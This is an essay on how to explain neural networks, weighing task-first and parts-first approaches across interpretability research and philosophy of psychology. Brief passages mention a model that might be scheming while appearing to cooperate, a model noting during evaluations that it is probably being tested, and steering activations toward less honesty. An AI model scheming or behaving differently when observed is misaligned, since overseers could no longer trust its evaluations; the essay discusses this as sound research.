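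In an informal essay, *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), Chris Olah argued for studying small pieces of a network "without an a priori theory", though he admitted that this was a strange decision for people whose real questions lie elsewhere. His reason was that researchers who start from a plausible guess tend to find evidence for it even when it is wrong. For example, image classifiers contain detectors for dog heads and, in the layers just before those, separate detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. A researcher might look for a dog-head detector in one of the earlier layers by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from the activations. The probe will succeed even though the network hasn't yet combined the snouts, fur and eyes into a dog head, because together they predict one very well.

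Ablation and patching would expose some of these mistakes, and researchers who start from the task can use both methods. The dog-head example is therefore stronger evidence against relying on probes than against task analysis. A bigger problem for task analysis is hypotheses that nobody thinks to test.

### What a task analysis can miss

Networks often solve problems in ways that people wouldn't. Sharkey and colleagues point out that image classifiers rely more on texture than people do, so they may recognise an elephant by its hide rather than its shape. Some classifiers have identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues took apart a small transformer that had learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. A person would probably add the ordinary way and carry, but the network used a Fourier transform, in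 effect turning each number into rotations around a circle and combining them.

Krakauer's method of drawing up a short list of candidate algorithms would have been hard to use here, since researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect. But Nanda and colleagues did know the task, because they had trained the network on it. They still had to find the algorithm, but knowing the task let them check whether the one they found would work.

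Nobody has a complete list of the tasks that a language model performs. Such models are trained mainly to predict the next token, which people are bad at. Sharkey and colleagues cite a comparison in which a model 1% of the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, predicted tokens better than humans did. People are therefore likely to overlook some of the tasks involved, and a search limited to the tasks they expect will miss those.

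Behaviour can also fail to separate the hypotheses that matter most. Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a model that may be scheming, which means secretly pursuing its own aims while appearing to cooperate. Gao, who works at OpenAI, was defending the goal of fully understanding networks while others, including Google DeepMind's team, were turning to more practical proxy tasks. He compares behavioural testing to debugging a program by printing messages as it runs. Each experiment yields a few bits of information, and a programmer's mistaken assumptions can survive many of them. A debugger lets the programmer inspect the program's state, and often reveals several wrong assumptions at once.

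Olah had a more ambitious hope, though he called it vague and highly speculative. Developers would like to be able to say that a model will never lie, which no number of tests can establish. If they had a complete set of the model's features, they might be able to check each one. A reply posted under Gao's essay argues that full understanding is unattainable. To be sure of even one answer about a model, a person would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in it that might make the answer wrong, and no person can take in that much detail. This is a good objection to expecting a guarantee, but a partial list of parts could still include some that nobody expected.

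### Explanations to be extracted

Anyone who starts from the parts assumes that a network has parts worth finding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend this assumption, which they call the Explanatory View. They argue that a network that does well on new inputs must have picked up regularities in its training data, and that the internal structure that captures those regularities explains its answers. On their view, researchers extract this explanation rather than invent it.

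An explanation of a network is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. Ordinary addition with carrying would be a behaviourally faithful account of Nanda's network, since it always gives the same answer, but it would not be explanatorily faithful.

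Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that researchers already know every weight in a network and still don't understand it, just as neuroscientists who studied a microprocessor had all the data they wanted and still didn't understand the chip. They also say that the programme depends on the conjecture that people can understand most of what matters in a network, which they don't try to prove. If models rely on concepts that nobody can translate into terms people understand, researchers who start from the parts may end up with little more than a very long list of them.

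Olah thought circuits could serve as a foundation for claims about a model, though he never intended researchers to do all their thinking at this level. Programmers rarely think about machine instructions, but they can trace a disputed claim about a program back to them. Researchers could similarly check larger claims about a model by breaking them down into claims about circuits, because whether a small enough circuit does what someone says it does is a mathematical question.

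### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers who divide up a network without naming a task need some other criterion for what counts as a part. Sparse autoencoders rely on the superposition hypothesis, which is that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly, as long as only a few are active at once.

A researcher runs a large amount of unlabelled text through the model and records the activations at one layer. For each token this gives a vector x, which might be 768 numbers long. The autoencoder's first half, the encoder, converts x into a code f with many thousands of entries, called latents:

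f = ReLU(Ex + b)

E is a matrix and b a vector, both learned in training, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original vector from the code:

x̂ = Df + c

Each column of the matrix D is a direction in the model's activation space, so the reconstruction x̂ is a sum of directions, weighted by the entries of f, plus a constant vector c. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make this loss as small as possible:

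L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The squared term measures how far the reconstruction is from the original. The bracket adds up the activity in the code, and penalising it pushes most entries to zero. The researcher chooses λ, which sets the trade-off between an accurate reconstruction and a sparse code. Researchers usually fix the length of each direction in D at one, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty without making the code sparser, by shrinking the entries and lengthening the directions. Another common design drops the penalty and keeps only the few largest entries for each token.

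After training a sparse autoencoder, the researcher looks at the passages on which a latent is most active and guesses what it stands for. The researcher doesn't have to specify a task before then. But as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder has already accepted the theory that features are directions and that few of them are active at once.

### Feature splitting

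The loss can also be lower when an autoencoder makes divisions that the model doesn't. Suppose a model represents "comma" by one direction and "French text" by a perpendicular direction, and a comma in a French sentence activates both with a strength of 1. An autoencoder with one latent for each direction has a penalty of 2λ. A single latent for French commas, pointing halfway between the two directions, would give the same reconstruction with a strength of √2, reducing the penalty to about 1.41λ. An autoencoder with spare latents will therefore tend to learn separate ones for French commas, German commas and so on, even if the model uses the same comma feature for all of them.

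A longer code tends to split features, and in the extreme case every example in the training data would have its own latent. The number of features and how finely they divide things up thus depend partly on the researcher's settings. They also depend on the training text. Sharkey and colleagues report that autoencoders trained on general text usually lack good latents for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat data have them. Someone who wants to find a refusal feature may therefore have to choose the data with refusal already in mind.

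Splitting is not necessarily an error, since "comma" and "French comma" can both be accurate descriptions, just as a map can show countries or provinces. Olah hoped that even millions of features would be manageable if they came in families, such as neurons for a given token in a given language. But splitting undermines the hope of a definitive list that someone could check from beginning to end.

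Sparse autoencoders also lose a lot of information. When one with 16 million latents was inserted into GPT-4, the model predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. And sparse autoencoders may be less necessary than researchers thought. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the ordinary neurons in MLP blocks give equally sparse descriptions.

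### Decomposing the weights

A sparse autoencoder describes a mechanism's inputs and outputs, but the weights do the computing. Researchers have therefore tried to decompose the weights directly. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applied one such method to GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, and located pieces of its weights that correspond to "golf" and "basketball". *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposed all the attention and MLP matrices of a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters.

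Their method writes each matrix W as a sum of simple pieces, called subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent responds to one direction in its input (v) and writes to one direction in its output (u). A matrix can be written as a sum of subcomponents in infinitely many ways, so the method needs a way to choose one. A separate network estimates how important each subcomponent is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training then reduces the number of important subcomponents as far as possible while keeping the model's output nearly the same when the unimportant ones are switched off.

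The output has to be preserved whether the unimportant subcomponents are all off, all on or anywhere in between. The method tests random combinations and also searches for the one that damages the output most. This is meant to prevent the decomposition from splitting one general mechanism into several specialized ones. For example, if it replaced a general comma mechanism with separate French and German pieces, and counted only the French piece as important in French text, the search could switch the German piece back on and spoil the output.

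Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by giving the method between half and four times as many subcomponents as in their main run. The method used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them every time. In their comparison, transcoders, which are relatives of sparse autoencoders that predict a layer's output from its input, used nearly all of their latents whether they had about 4,000 or 32,000. This is the best available reply to the objection that researchers choose the number of parts themselves, but it is only partial. Bushnaq and colleagues still chose what to penalise, and they say they have no reason to believe their measures of simplicity are the best ones.

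The method also found mechanisms that few people would have listed as tasks. In one attention layer, a pair of subcomponents makes the model attend from a form of "to be" back to the word "it", as in "it is likely that". Another pair makes the model attend to the previous token, and it works across several attention heads, though researchers usually attribute this behavior to a single head.

The decomposition is still rough. When unimportant subcomponents are switched off at random, the model predicts text only about as well as it did 27% of the way through training. Twenty steps of the damaging search change the model's output moderately, and 320 steps wreck it.

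Working from the model's own weights avoids one kind of error. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can write to several later layers, on a toy network with known logic. The transcoders sometimes replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps, which matched the network's behaviour but misdescribed how it worked.

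### Weight-sparse transformers and their twenty tasks

At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to train models that would be easier to break down into parts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained. Each neuron had few connections, which made the model less likely to spread a concept across many neurons.

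To measure the benefit, they wrote 20 tasks by hand, each requiring the model to choose between two ways of continuing some code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. They then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task to a fixed standard with everything else frozen at its average activity. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit's few nodes from the intact model badly damaged its performance on the task.

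The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another detects whether it is single or double. An attention head later copies the type from the opening mark. Another circuit, for closing nested lists, measures how deeply the brackets are nested by averaging a signal over all the preceding tokens. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. Long lists did cause this error, both in the original model and in dense models of similar ability.

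That is strong evidence that they understood the circuit. But people chose all 20 tasks, and each task determined which nodes belonged to its circuit, so Krakauer could reasonably claim the study as a success for his side. Gao and colleagues hoped that researchers would eventually be able to trace circuits without task data, and they estimated how hard this would be. The main components of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, 9 of which the circuit uses, so they were optimistic about tracing it this way. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and the parts they left out of their description have another 1,217, so they thought progress without task data would be difficult. They had chosen which circuits to study closely based on how simple they looked, and Leo Gao concedes in his essay that neurons chosen at random from the model are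 generally much harder to interpret. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as equally capable dense ones, so nobody is likely to build a leading model this way.

Choosing a task and cutting away everything else can also produce a circuit that the model doesn't use. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, reproduced the main results and then tried the same procedure on a nonsense task. Given "when rita went to the woods," the model had to answer "when", and for a male name it had to answer "is". About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she". Drori also ran the procedure on sentences about two people of opposite genders, in which the correct pronoun referred to the first. It often found a circuit that chose whichever pronoun didn't match the second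 person's gender. That rule fails when both people have the same gender, but the full model got 81% of those sentences right, so it must have been doing something else.

Bushnaq and colleagues met the same problem with the sentence "The princess lost her crown". Their model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They found six subcomponents that were enough to predict that word, and keeping only those raised the probability to 0.895. But when they let the damaging search switch other subcomponents back on, the probability fell below 0.0005. A version of the procedure that allowed for this search kept 150 subcomponents. The original six could produce the right word, but they were far from a full account of how the model chose it.

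Defenders of starting from the parts can fairly say that these failures came from letting a task define the circuit, but fixing them doesn't require starting from the parts. Bushnaq and colleagues chose the word "her" before finding the 150 subcomponents, just as they had before finding the six, and got a better answer the second time because they used a harder test.

### Where the names come from

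In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) sampled single weights from four small models without first choosing a task. They set each weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote up to 100 short Python functions meant to pick out those places. To test a function, they kept the weight only at the places it selected, and then only everywhere else. For a good function, the first test had to recover at least 75% of the weight's effect and the second no more than 25%. The function also had to meet these thresholds reliably on new text and select no more than half of all tokens.

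About 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model passed the test, as did about 10% in a sparse model of Drori's. In the dense counterpart of Drori's model, 1.5% passed, and in Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model, 0.4% did. One weight mattered at the words "import" and "from". A neuron that seemed to detect numbers had separate input weights for numbers of one, two and three digits. So researchers can explain some parts without first choosing a behaviour, although most weights failed the test even in the sparse models.

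A description still depends on the vocabulary of whoever writes it. The Python functions could refer only to nearby tokens, so a weight that mattered whenever a phrase referred to a person would have failed, even if its role was simple. Bushnaq and colleagues also had trouble with automatic labels, which missed that two subcomponents respond mainly to tokens near the start of a text and that another matters when the model is about to predict an object pronoun. If a network uses a category that has no name in English, a person or a language model will probably label it with the nearest category that has one.

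Human categories therefore return when researchers name the parts, but do less harm at that stage than at the start. Bushnaq and colleagues could correct a bad label by checking the same subcomponent on more examples. If they had searched only for parts that handle pronouns and brackets, they would probably have missed the pair that attends from "is" back to "it".

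## The case for functional explanations that need no mechanism

Krakauer and Olah disagree about where to begin, but both expect a good explanation to eventually include a mechanism. Many philosophers of psychology think an explanation of behaviour can be complete without one. They call psychology autonomous, meaning that psychologists can explain behaviour before neuroscientists identify the parts that produce it. Some AI researchers similarly explain what a network does by what its developers trained it to do, without examining its weights.

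### Pegs, pain and money

In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam described a board with two holes, a round one an inch across and a square one an inch wide. A rigid cube slightly less than an inch wide goes through the square hole but not the round one. Putnam thought the facts that matter are that the cube and board are rigid and that the diagonal of the cube's face is longer than an inch. These facts explain the result equally well for wood and steel. He thought that calculating the path of every particle in the cube and the board would be a poor explanation, even if the calculation succeeded, because it would obscure these facts.

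Putnam had already made a similar argument about minds in 1967. People, reptiles and octopuses presumably all feel pain, though their nervous systems differ greatly. If pain is a particular physical state of the brain, all these animals must share that state when they are in pain, and no animal can be in it otherwise. Putnam thought it more likely that pain is a functional state, defined by its relations to injuries, other mental states and behaviour.

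Fodor (1974) turned multiple realizability into an argument against reductivism, the view that all the special sciences, such as psychology and economics, reduce to physics. Suppose a special science has a law that situations of type S₁ bring about situations of type S₂:

S₁ → S₂

To reduce this law to physics, someone would need a physical law, P₁ → P₂, and further laws matching S₁ to P₁ and S₂ to P₂. Fodor objected that the physical side of a match will usually be a long list:

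S₁ ↔ P₁ or P₂ or P₃ or …

*Linguistics as a “special science”* (Elffers, 2019) recounts one of Fodor's examples, monetary exchange. People can pay with wampum, with dollar bills or by signing a cheque, and physics has no category that covers all of these and nothing else. Fodor accepted that every payment is a physical event, but he denied that such a mixed list could appear in a law of physics.

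The philosopher Jaegwon Kim replied in 1992 that a mixed list is a problem for the special science too. Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, gives Kim's example of jade, which is really two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. A geologist who has tested only jadeite can't assume that nephrite behaves the same way. Similarly, if pain has different physical causes in people and octopuses, experiments on people may reveal little about octopuses.

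This warning is good, but it applies less when something has made the different systems behave alike. Engineers designed both mechanical and electronic tills to add, so a shopkeeper can expect the same total from either. Training does something similar for neural networks, but only for behaviour that affected the training score.

### Capacities without parts

Cummins thought psychologists mostly explain capacities rather than discover laws. In his assembly line example, described earlier, a worker or machine did each step. In 1983 he argued that psychologists can also break a person's capacity into simpler capacities of the whole person, without assigning any of them to a part.

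His example was an afterimage, the patch people see after looking at a bright light. When someone projects one onto a wall and walks towards it, it seems to shrink. Cummins explained this by the capacities to register the size of an image on the retina, to judge distance, and to combine the two. Roughly,

apparent size = retinal size × distance.

An afterimage always covers the same patch of retina, so it looks half as large against a surface half as far away. This explanation leaves open whether each capacity it relies on has its own place in the brain, but Cummins required separate evidence that people have these capacities. For example, someone who says a child does division by copying numbers and multiplying should check that the child can do both.

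Daniel Weiskopf goes a step further. Weiskopf (2011), in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, argues that a psychological model can contain parts that interact causally and still not describe a mechanism, because its parts needn't match parts of the brain. One of his examples is ALCOVE, John Kruschke's 1992 model of how people sort things into categories. ALCOVE stores each example a person has met as a point in a space whose dimensions are properties such as size and colour. A new object x activates a stored example y more strongly the closer together they are:

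activation = exp[−c(a₁|x₁ − y₁| + a₂|x₂ − y₂| + …)]

The constant c controls how quickly activation falls with distance, and each a is how much attention a person gives to one property. When people attend closely to colour, even a small difference in colour greatly reduces activation. The model then assigns the item to the category whose stored examples are most active.

ALCOVE matches how people categorize things quite well. But Weiskopf doubts that the brain has a particular place where attention adjusts these distances, and he thinks memories of the examples are probably spread across large areas of cortex. He uses the term "functional abstraction" for dividing a system by what it does, even where the divisions cut across its anatomy.

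Some models include parts that couldn't exist. In 1992 John Hummel and Irving Biederman published JIM, a model that recognises objects by breaking them into simple solid shapes such as cones and cylinders. Units that represent features of the same shape fire together, coordinated by links that carry signals infinitely fast. Hummel and Biederman knew that brains have no such links. Weiskopf regards the links as a useful fiction, since distant brain regions do synchronise somehow.

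ALCOVE supports Weiskopf's view better than JIM does. Its equation predicts what will happen if people pay more attention to colour, and an experimenter can test the prediction by rewarding people for using colour. JIM's links reproduce synchrony but don't explain how a brain achieves it. They are placeholders for that explanation, which is roughly what Weiskopf's opponents mean by a sketch.

### The mechanism-sketch objection

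Piccinini and Craver argued in 2011 that every functional analysis is an incomplete description of a mechanism. They said that adding the missing parts turns it into a full mechanistic explanation, so psychology isn't a separate kind of science. In the blog post *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, written while they were preparing the paper, Piccinini called functional analyses "just elliptical mechanistic explanations".

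Their main reason was that anyone can break a capacity down in many ways. A child might divide 12 by 3 by subtracting threes or by remembering a multiplication table. Craver had argued that if the boxes in a psychologist's diagram don't correspond to real components, the diagram either redescribes the behaviour or shows only how the child might do it.

Weiskopf replied that this mixes up two questions. Whether a model shows how something actually works depends on the evidence for it, which can come from behaviour. Saul Sternberg's memory experiments of the 1960s, which the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro used against Piccinini and Craver in 2017, illustrate this. Participants memorised a list of numbers, then saw a test number and pulled a lever to show whether it had been on the list. Suppose they compared it with the numbers on the list one at a time. If they stopped when they found a match,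 a list of n numbers would need (n + 1)/2 comparisons on average when the test number was present and n when it was absent, so they should have been quicker to say yes than no. Sternberg found equal response times and concluded that people check the whole list even after finding a match.

Sternberg thus ruled out one algorithm without any data on the brain. However, James Townsend showed in the 1970s that a system that compares all the items at once, dividing a limited capacity among them, can produce the same response times as one that checks them in sequence. Piccinini and Craver could fairly say that information about the parts might settle which is right, but Sternberg had still learned something about how people actually do the task.

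Povich, who defends the mechanists, agrees with Weiskopf that a good explanation lets people answer questions about what would happen if things were different, and helps them control the system. They disagree about which models can do this. Weiskopf points out that researchers can run ALCOVE on new data or deliberately damage it, but that only gives them control over a computer program. His better evidence is that experimenters can use rewards or distractions to change what people attend to.

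Barberis, in *Functional Analyses, Mechanistic Explanations, and Explanatory Tradeoffs*, separates Piccinini and Craver's position into three theses: that functional and mechanistic explanations are of the same kind, that functional analysis is a type of mechanistic explanation, and that functional analyses are unsatisfactory sketches. Someone could accept the first and reject the third, since a description that leaves out parts can still be satisfactory for its purpose. Filling in the parts may also be harder than the word "sketch" implies. According to *Explanatory autonomy of cognitive models*, psychologists and neuroscientists use different theoretical terms, explain different experimental results and test their models by different methods.

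Rumana offers the most useful compromise. She thinks the sketch argument works for a complete account of a single event, such as everything that affected one participant's response on one trial. Such an account would have to include the participant's brain. But she thinks the argument fails for explanations of a general type of behaviour, because individuals with different parts may show the same functional pattern. It also fails for explanations of why one thing happened rather than another, such as why a participant took this long to respond rather than less time. Most of the explanations psychologists give are of these two kinds, so on this account the sketch argument doesn't apply to most psychological explanations.

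Rumana also suggests that functional analysis may involve something no mechanism contains, namely the task. Sternberg's instructions made one lever correct and the other incorrect, whatever was happening in a participant's head. If tasks are independent of mechanisms in this way, explaining how participants got the right answer means describing how their mental steps fit the structure of the task. Someone who thinks a task is just what a mechanism does, or evolved to do, won't accept this. Rumana doesn't try to refute that view, but she thinks much of the dispute depends on whether tasks are independent of mechanisms.

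### Two kinds of understanding

Psychologists have also studied whether people reason differently when they think about functions. In *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding*, Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld describe an experiment in which participants read about an imaginary plant called a narp. A gene called XP2 causes its speckled pattern, which attracts butterflies that help with pollination. Participants explained in a sentence why narps are speckled, and could mention the gene, the butterflies or both. They then decided whether other facts about the speckles, such as their high contrast, would hold for other plants. Those who had mentioned the butterflies were more likely to extend these facts to another plant that attracts butterflies, and less likely to extend them to one with the XP2 gene.

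Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld conclude that functional and mechanistic understanding are about different things. They argue more tentatively that the two are also different kinds of understanding, for two reasons. First, knowing what something is for provides a standard for judging it, so an alarm clock that doesn't wake its owner is a bad one, whereas a causal process by itself is neither good nor bad. Second, people can be satisfied with the explanation that a clock beeps to wake its owner without knowing whether it works electronically or pneumatically, while a mechanistic explanation has to describe what happens inside.

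The second reason only weakly supports autonomy, because people are often satisfied too easily. They overestimate how well they understand how helicopters and flush toilets work, possibly because they mistake knowing what a device does for knowing how it does it. Adults are also more likely to accept unscientific explanations such as "water condenses to moisten the air" when they have to answer quickly. These results suggest that functional explanations come naturally to people, but they do not show that such explanations are complete.

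### Explaining a network by how it learned

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording proposed explaining artificial neural networks without analysing their parts. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define and train a network that recognises objects. The trained network may have millions of weights, and nobody has a comparably short description of those. They concluded that such networks are far easier to understand through the code that makes them. They conjectured that brains are similar, and that neuroscientists should pay more attention to learning and development.

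The code specifies an objective, which measures how badly the network is doing, an architecture, which determines how its units connect, and a learning rule for changing the weights. In its simplest form the rule is

new weight = old weight − η × ∂L/∂w

where L is the error that the objective measures, ∂L/∂w is how much the error would change if the weight w changed slightly, and η is the size of the step. An architecture can explain a lot by itself. Many image classifiers apply the same small filters at every position in an image, which largely explains why they can recognise a cat in any corner, whatever the filters detect.

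However, the description is short partly because it leaves out the training data. The same code can produce a network that recognises dogs or one that recognises tumours, depending on the training images. Anyone who wants to know why a network confuses huskies with wolves must study those images or the network.

### Embers of Autoregression

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues used an explanation of this type to predict language models' mistakes. They reasoned that a system trained to predict the next word would do better on common tasks than on rare ones, and better when the correct answer was likely text. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, including the letter counting described earlier.

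Another task used a shift cipher, which shifts each letter forward a fixed number of places in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "the cat" becomes "gur png". GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence but only 13% when it was an improbable one, even though the decoding procedure is the same in both cases.

Bayes' rule shows why a good predictor of text might behave like this:

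P(message | cipher) ∝ P(cipher | message) × P(message)

With a known shift, only one message could have produced the cipher text. A perfect decoder would give every other message a probability of zero, however common it was. But a decoder that can't identify every letter with certainty has several candidates left. Suppose the evidence from the letters favors "cot" over "cat" by four to one, but "cat" is 20 times as common in that sentence. The decoder should then give "cat" five times the probability of "cot", even when the correct word is "cot".

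*Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* mentions a related finding from the same research, that a model could decode a shift cipher but had trouble encoding text with it. This also fits the explanation, because the correct output when encoding is a string of letters that rarely appears in ordinary text.

McCoy and colleagues repeated the tests in 2024 on o1, an OpenAI model trained further to reason before it answers. It did much better than GPT-4, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 92% for the most probable sentences to 47% for the least probable. It also tended to use more reasoning steps when the answer was improbable. These are old models, and a newer one might decode both kinds of sentence perfectly. Accuracy would then no longer show any effect of probability, but the number of steps still might.

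### The user's task and the training task

A user asked GPT-4 to decode a message, but its developers had trained it mainly to predict text. Either task could be the one to describe at Marr's computational level.

The user's task determines which answer is correct, much as Sternberg's instructions determined which lever was correct, and it explains why a successful model outputs "cot". Unlike the user's task, the training task gives a reason to expect more mistakes on improbable sentences, but it doesn't show that the model can decode ciphers at all, or that "cat" is a mistake. Someone explaining the model's errors therefore needs the user's task to identify them and the training task to predict where they will occur.

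Developers now also train models on human ratings and reward them for correct answers, so models no longer have a single training task. Rewarding correct answers brings training closer to what users want, and may account for much of o1's improvement. The remaining gap suggests that earlier training on text still matters. But with several objectives to choose from, a researcher can always attribute a model's successes to one and its failures to another. McCoy and colleagues avoided this problem by working out which errors to expect from next-word prediction.

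The errors alone don't prove that next-word prediction caused them. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) point out that both people and language models let their knowledge of the world interfere with judgements of whether an argument is logically valid. People also guess likely words when reading a smudged letter, without having been trained on internet text. A stronger test would compare models that differ only in how they were trained.

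### Prompting as behavioural science

In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, Ari Holtzman and Chenhao Tan defend experiments that use only a model's ordinary inputs and outputs. They distinguish prompt engineering, the search for wording that works, from prompt science, which tests claims about how a model behaves. For example, researchers found that adding "let's think step by step" to a prompt improved scores on mathematical problems. This claim could have been false, and anyone can test it on another model.

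Holtzman and Tan compare a language model to an intelligent alien, and suggest that people might learn more about the alien by playing cards with it than by dissecting it. They say that prompting has revealed abilities nobody was looking for, while interpretability has mostly confirmed hypotheses that researchers already had. Olah expected instead that looking at the parts would reveal what researchers had failed to imagine. On abilities, the evidence so far supports Holtzman and Tan, because step-by-step reasoning, which prompting revealed, is a far more important discovery than a component that attends from "is" back to "it", which interpretability found. But prompting can only reveal behaviour that some prompt brings out.

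They also claim that language models, unlike people, don't behave differently when observed, but this is out of date. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during evaluations that it was probably being tested. Experimenters now have to worry that models will behave differently when tested, almost as psychologists do with people.

A prompting study can also identify a cause without explaining why it works. It can show, for example, that five words improve a model's mathematics. Holtzman and Tan suggest that worked reasoning tends to accompany correct answers in the training text, so a phrase that introduces reasoning makes the model produce more of it. This functional explanation is plausible, but the improvement in scores is not enough to confirm it.

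### Populations instead of circuits

David Barack and Krakauer described a position between studying behaviour and tracing circuits in *Two views on the cognitive brain* (2021). On what they call the Sherringtonian view, after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, neuroscientists explain thinking by particular neurons and the signals they send each other. On the Hopfieldian view, after the physicist John Hopfield, they explain it by the activity of whole populations. The activity of 1,000 neurons at one moment is a point in a space with 1,000 dimensions, and a decision might be a path through this space that ends in one of two regions. The connections between particular neurons are secondary on this view. Barack and Krakauer think only the Hopfieldian view can provide the main explanations of cognition.

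This view looks inside the brain but still allows for multiple realizability, since differently wired networks could follow the same path. In 2023 Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adopted it for language models under the name representation engineering. To study honesty, a researcher can give a model pairs of prompts, one asking for an honest answer and the other for a dishonest one, and record the activations h at some layer. The differences within the pairs yield a direction v that separates the two conditions. The researcher can then measure how far new activations point that way, or push them further along it:

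score = h · v

h′ = h + αv

A positive α should make the model more honest and a negative one less honest. Neither step requires knowing which heads or neurons are responsible.

Craver's criteria for whether a part is real, as Weiskopf lists them, include having stable properties, being detectable by several independent methods and responding to intervention. Such a direction in the model could meet all three even though it has no neurons to itself. But successful steering doesn't show that the researcher has named the direction correctly. If the honest prompts were also more formal, v might partly represent formality. Olah's objection to probes applies here too.

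Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott later argued that this approach should take priority over reverse engineering. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) compares language models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. A leading model's weights take up terabytes, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone can compress them into a paragraph a person could understand. A summary that short would leave out the unusual cases, where safety problems often arise.

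The best evidence for defenders of functional explanations was the record of mechanistic research up to 2025. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence in one dataset, but it responded to another kind in a different dataset. Google DeepMind researchers spent months tracing a mechanism in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, but the parts they found worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. DeepMind also found that sparse autoencoders were worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests.

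That was a good reason to spend less on those methods, but the argument about compression also applies to representation engineering. A single direction for honesty leaves out at least as many unusual cases as a circuit does. The comparison with weather is also less helpful than it looks. Meteorologists can ignore molecules because they know temperature and pressure summarise what matters about them, but researchers don't yet know whether "honesty" summarises a language model's activity equally well. Their ability to steer a model with it is only early evidence that it does.

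### From the objective to the algorithm

In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Matthew Kelly (2026) makes a more general objection to explaining language models by what they learned to do. Kelly accepts that these models match patterns in text, in the sense that training rewards them for predicting the next token, but argues that calling this pattern matching "says almost nothing about the algorithm". Kelly compares it to describing a river as gravity acting on water, which is true but doesn't explain why the river carved one valley rather than another.

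Induction heads, for instance, form abruptly early in training, at the same time as the model becomes much better at learning from examples in its prompt. The training objective is the same before and after, so it can't by itself explain why the change came when it did. Knowing the objective also wouldn't have led anyone to expect these particular heads.

Griffiths and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about rules. Logic and grammar help describe the problems that people and networks have to solve, but neither people nor networks follow the rules perfectly. Knowing the rules is therefore only a first step toward knowing the algorithm. Griffiths and colleagues think neural networks may give a more precise account of how people approximate the rules than a purely rule-based model can.

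Kelly doesn't think a list of circuits would be enough either, comparing it to a parts list for an engine. Kelly wants a theory in between and suggests treating language models as systems that compress text, keeping patterns that recur across their training data but losing the connections between particular statements and the evidence for them. This might explain why a model can write something that looks exactly like a citation but doesn't refer to a real source. So far, Kelly's suggestion is a proposal for what a theory should cover and doesn't specify the steps of any algorithm.

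Kelly accepts that the training objective explains many systematic errors without any further mechanism, so the objection does not undermine McCoy's predictions. The objection matters more to someone who wants to correct the errors. One model might misread the letters of a cipher and fill the gaps with likely words, while another might decode every letter correctly and then replace an unlikely word with a common one. Both would do worse on improbable sentences, and next-word prediction would explain both patterns, but a developer would have to fix the two models in different ways.

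## The case for working on function and mechanism together

In *Looking down, around, and up*, William Bechtel (2009) advised researchers studying the mind to work in three directions. Looking down means taking a mechanism apart to find its components and what each one does. Looking around means working out how the components are organised, and looking up means studying the surroundings in which the mechanism operates. On this view, researchers need to keep returning to both the task and the parts, because what they learn in one direction changes what they should look for in the others.

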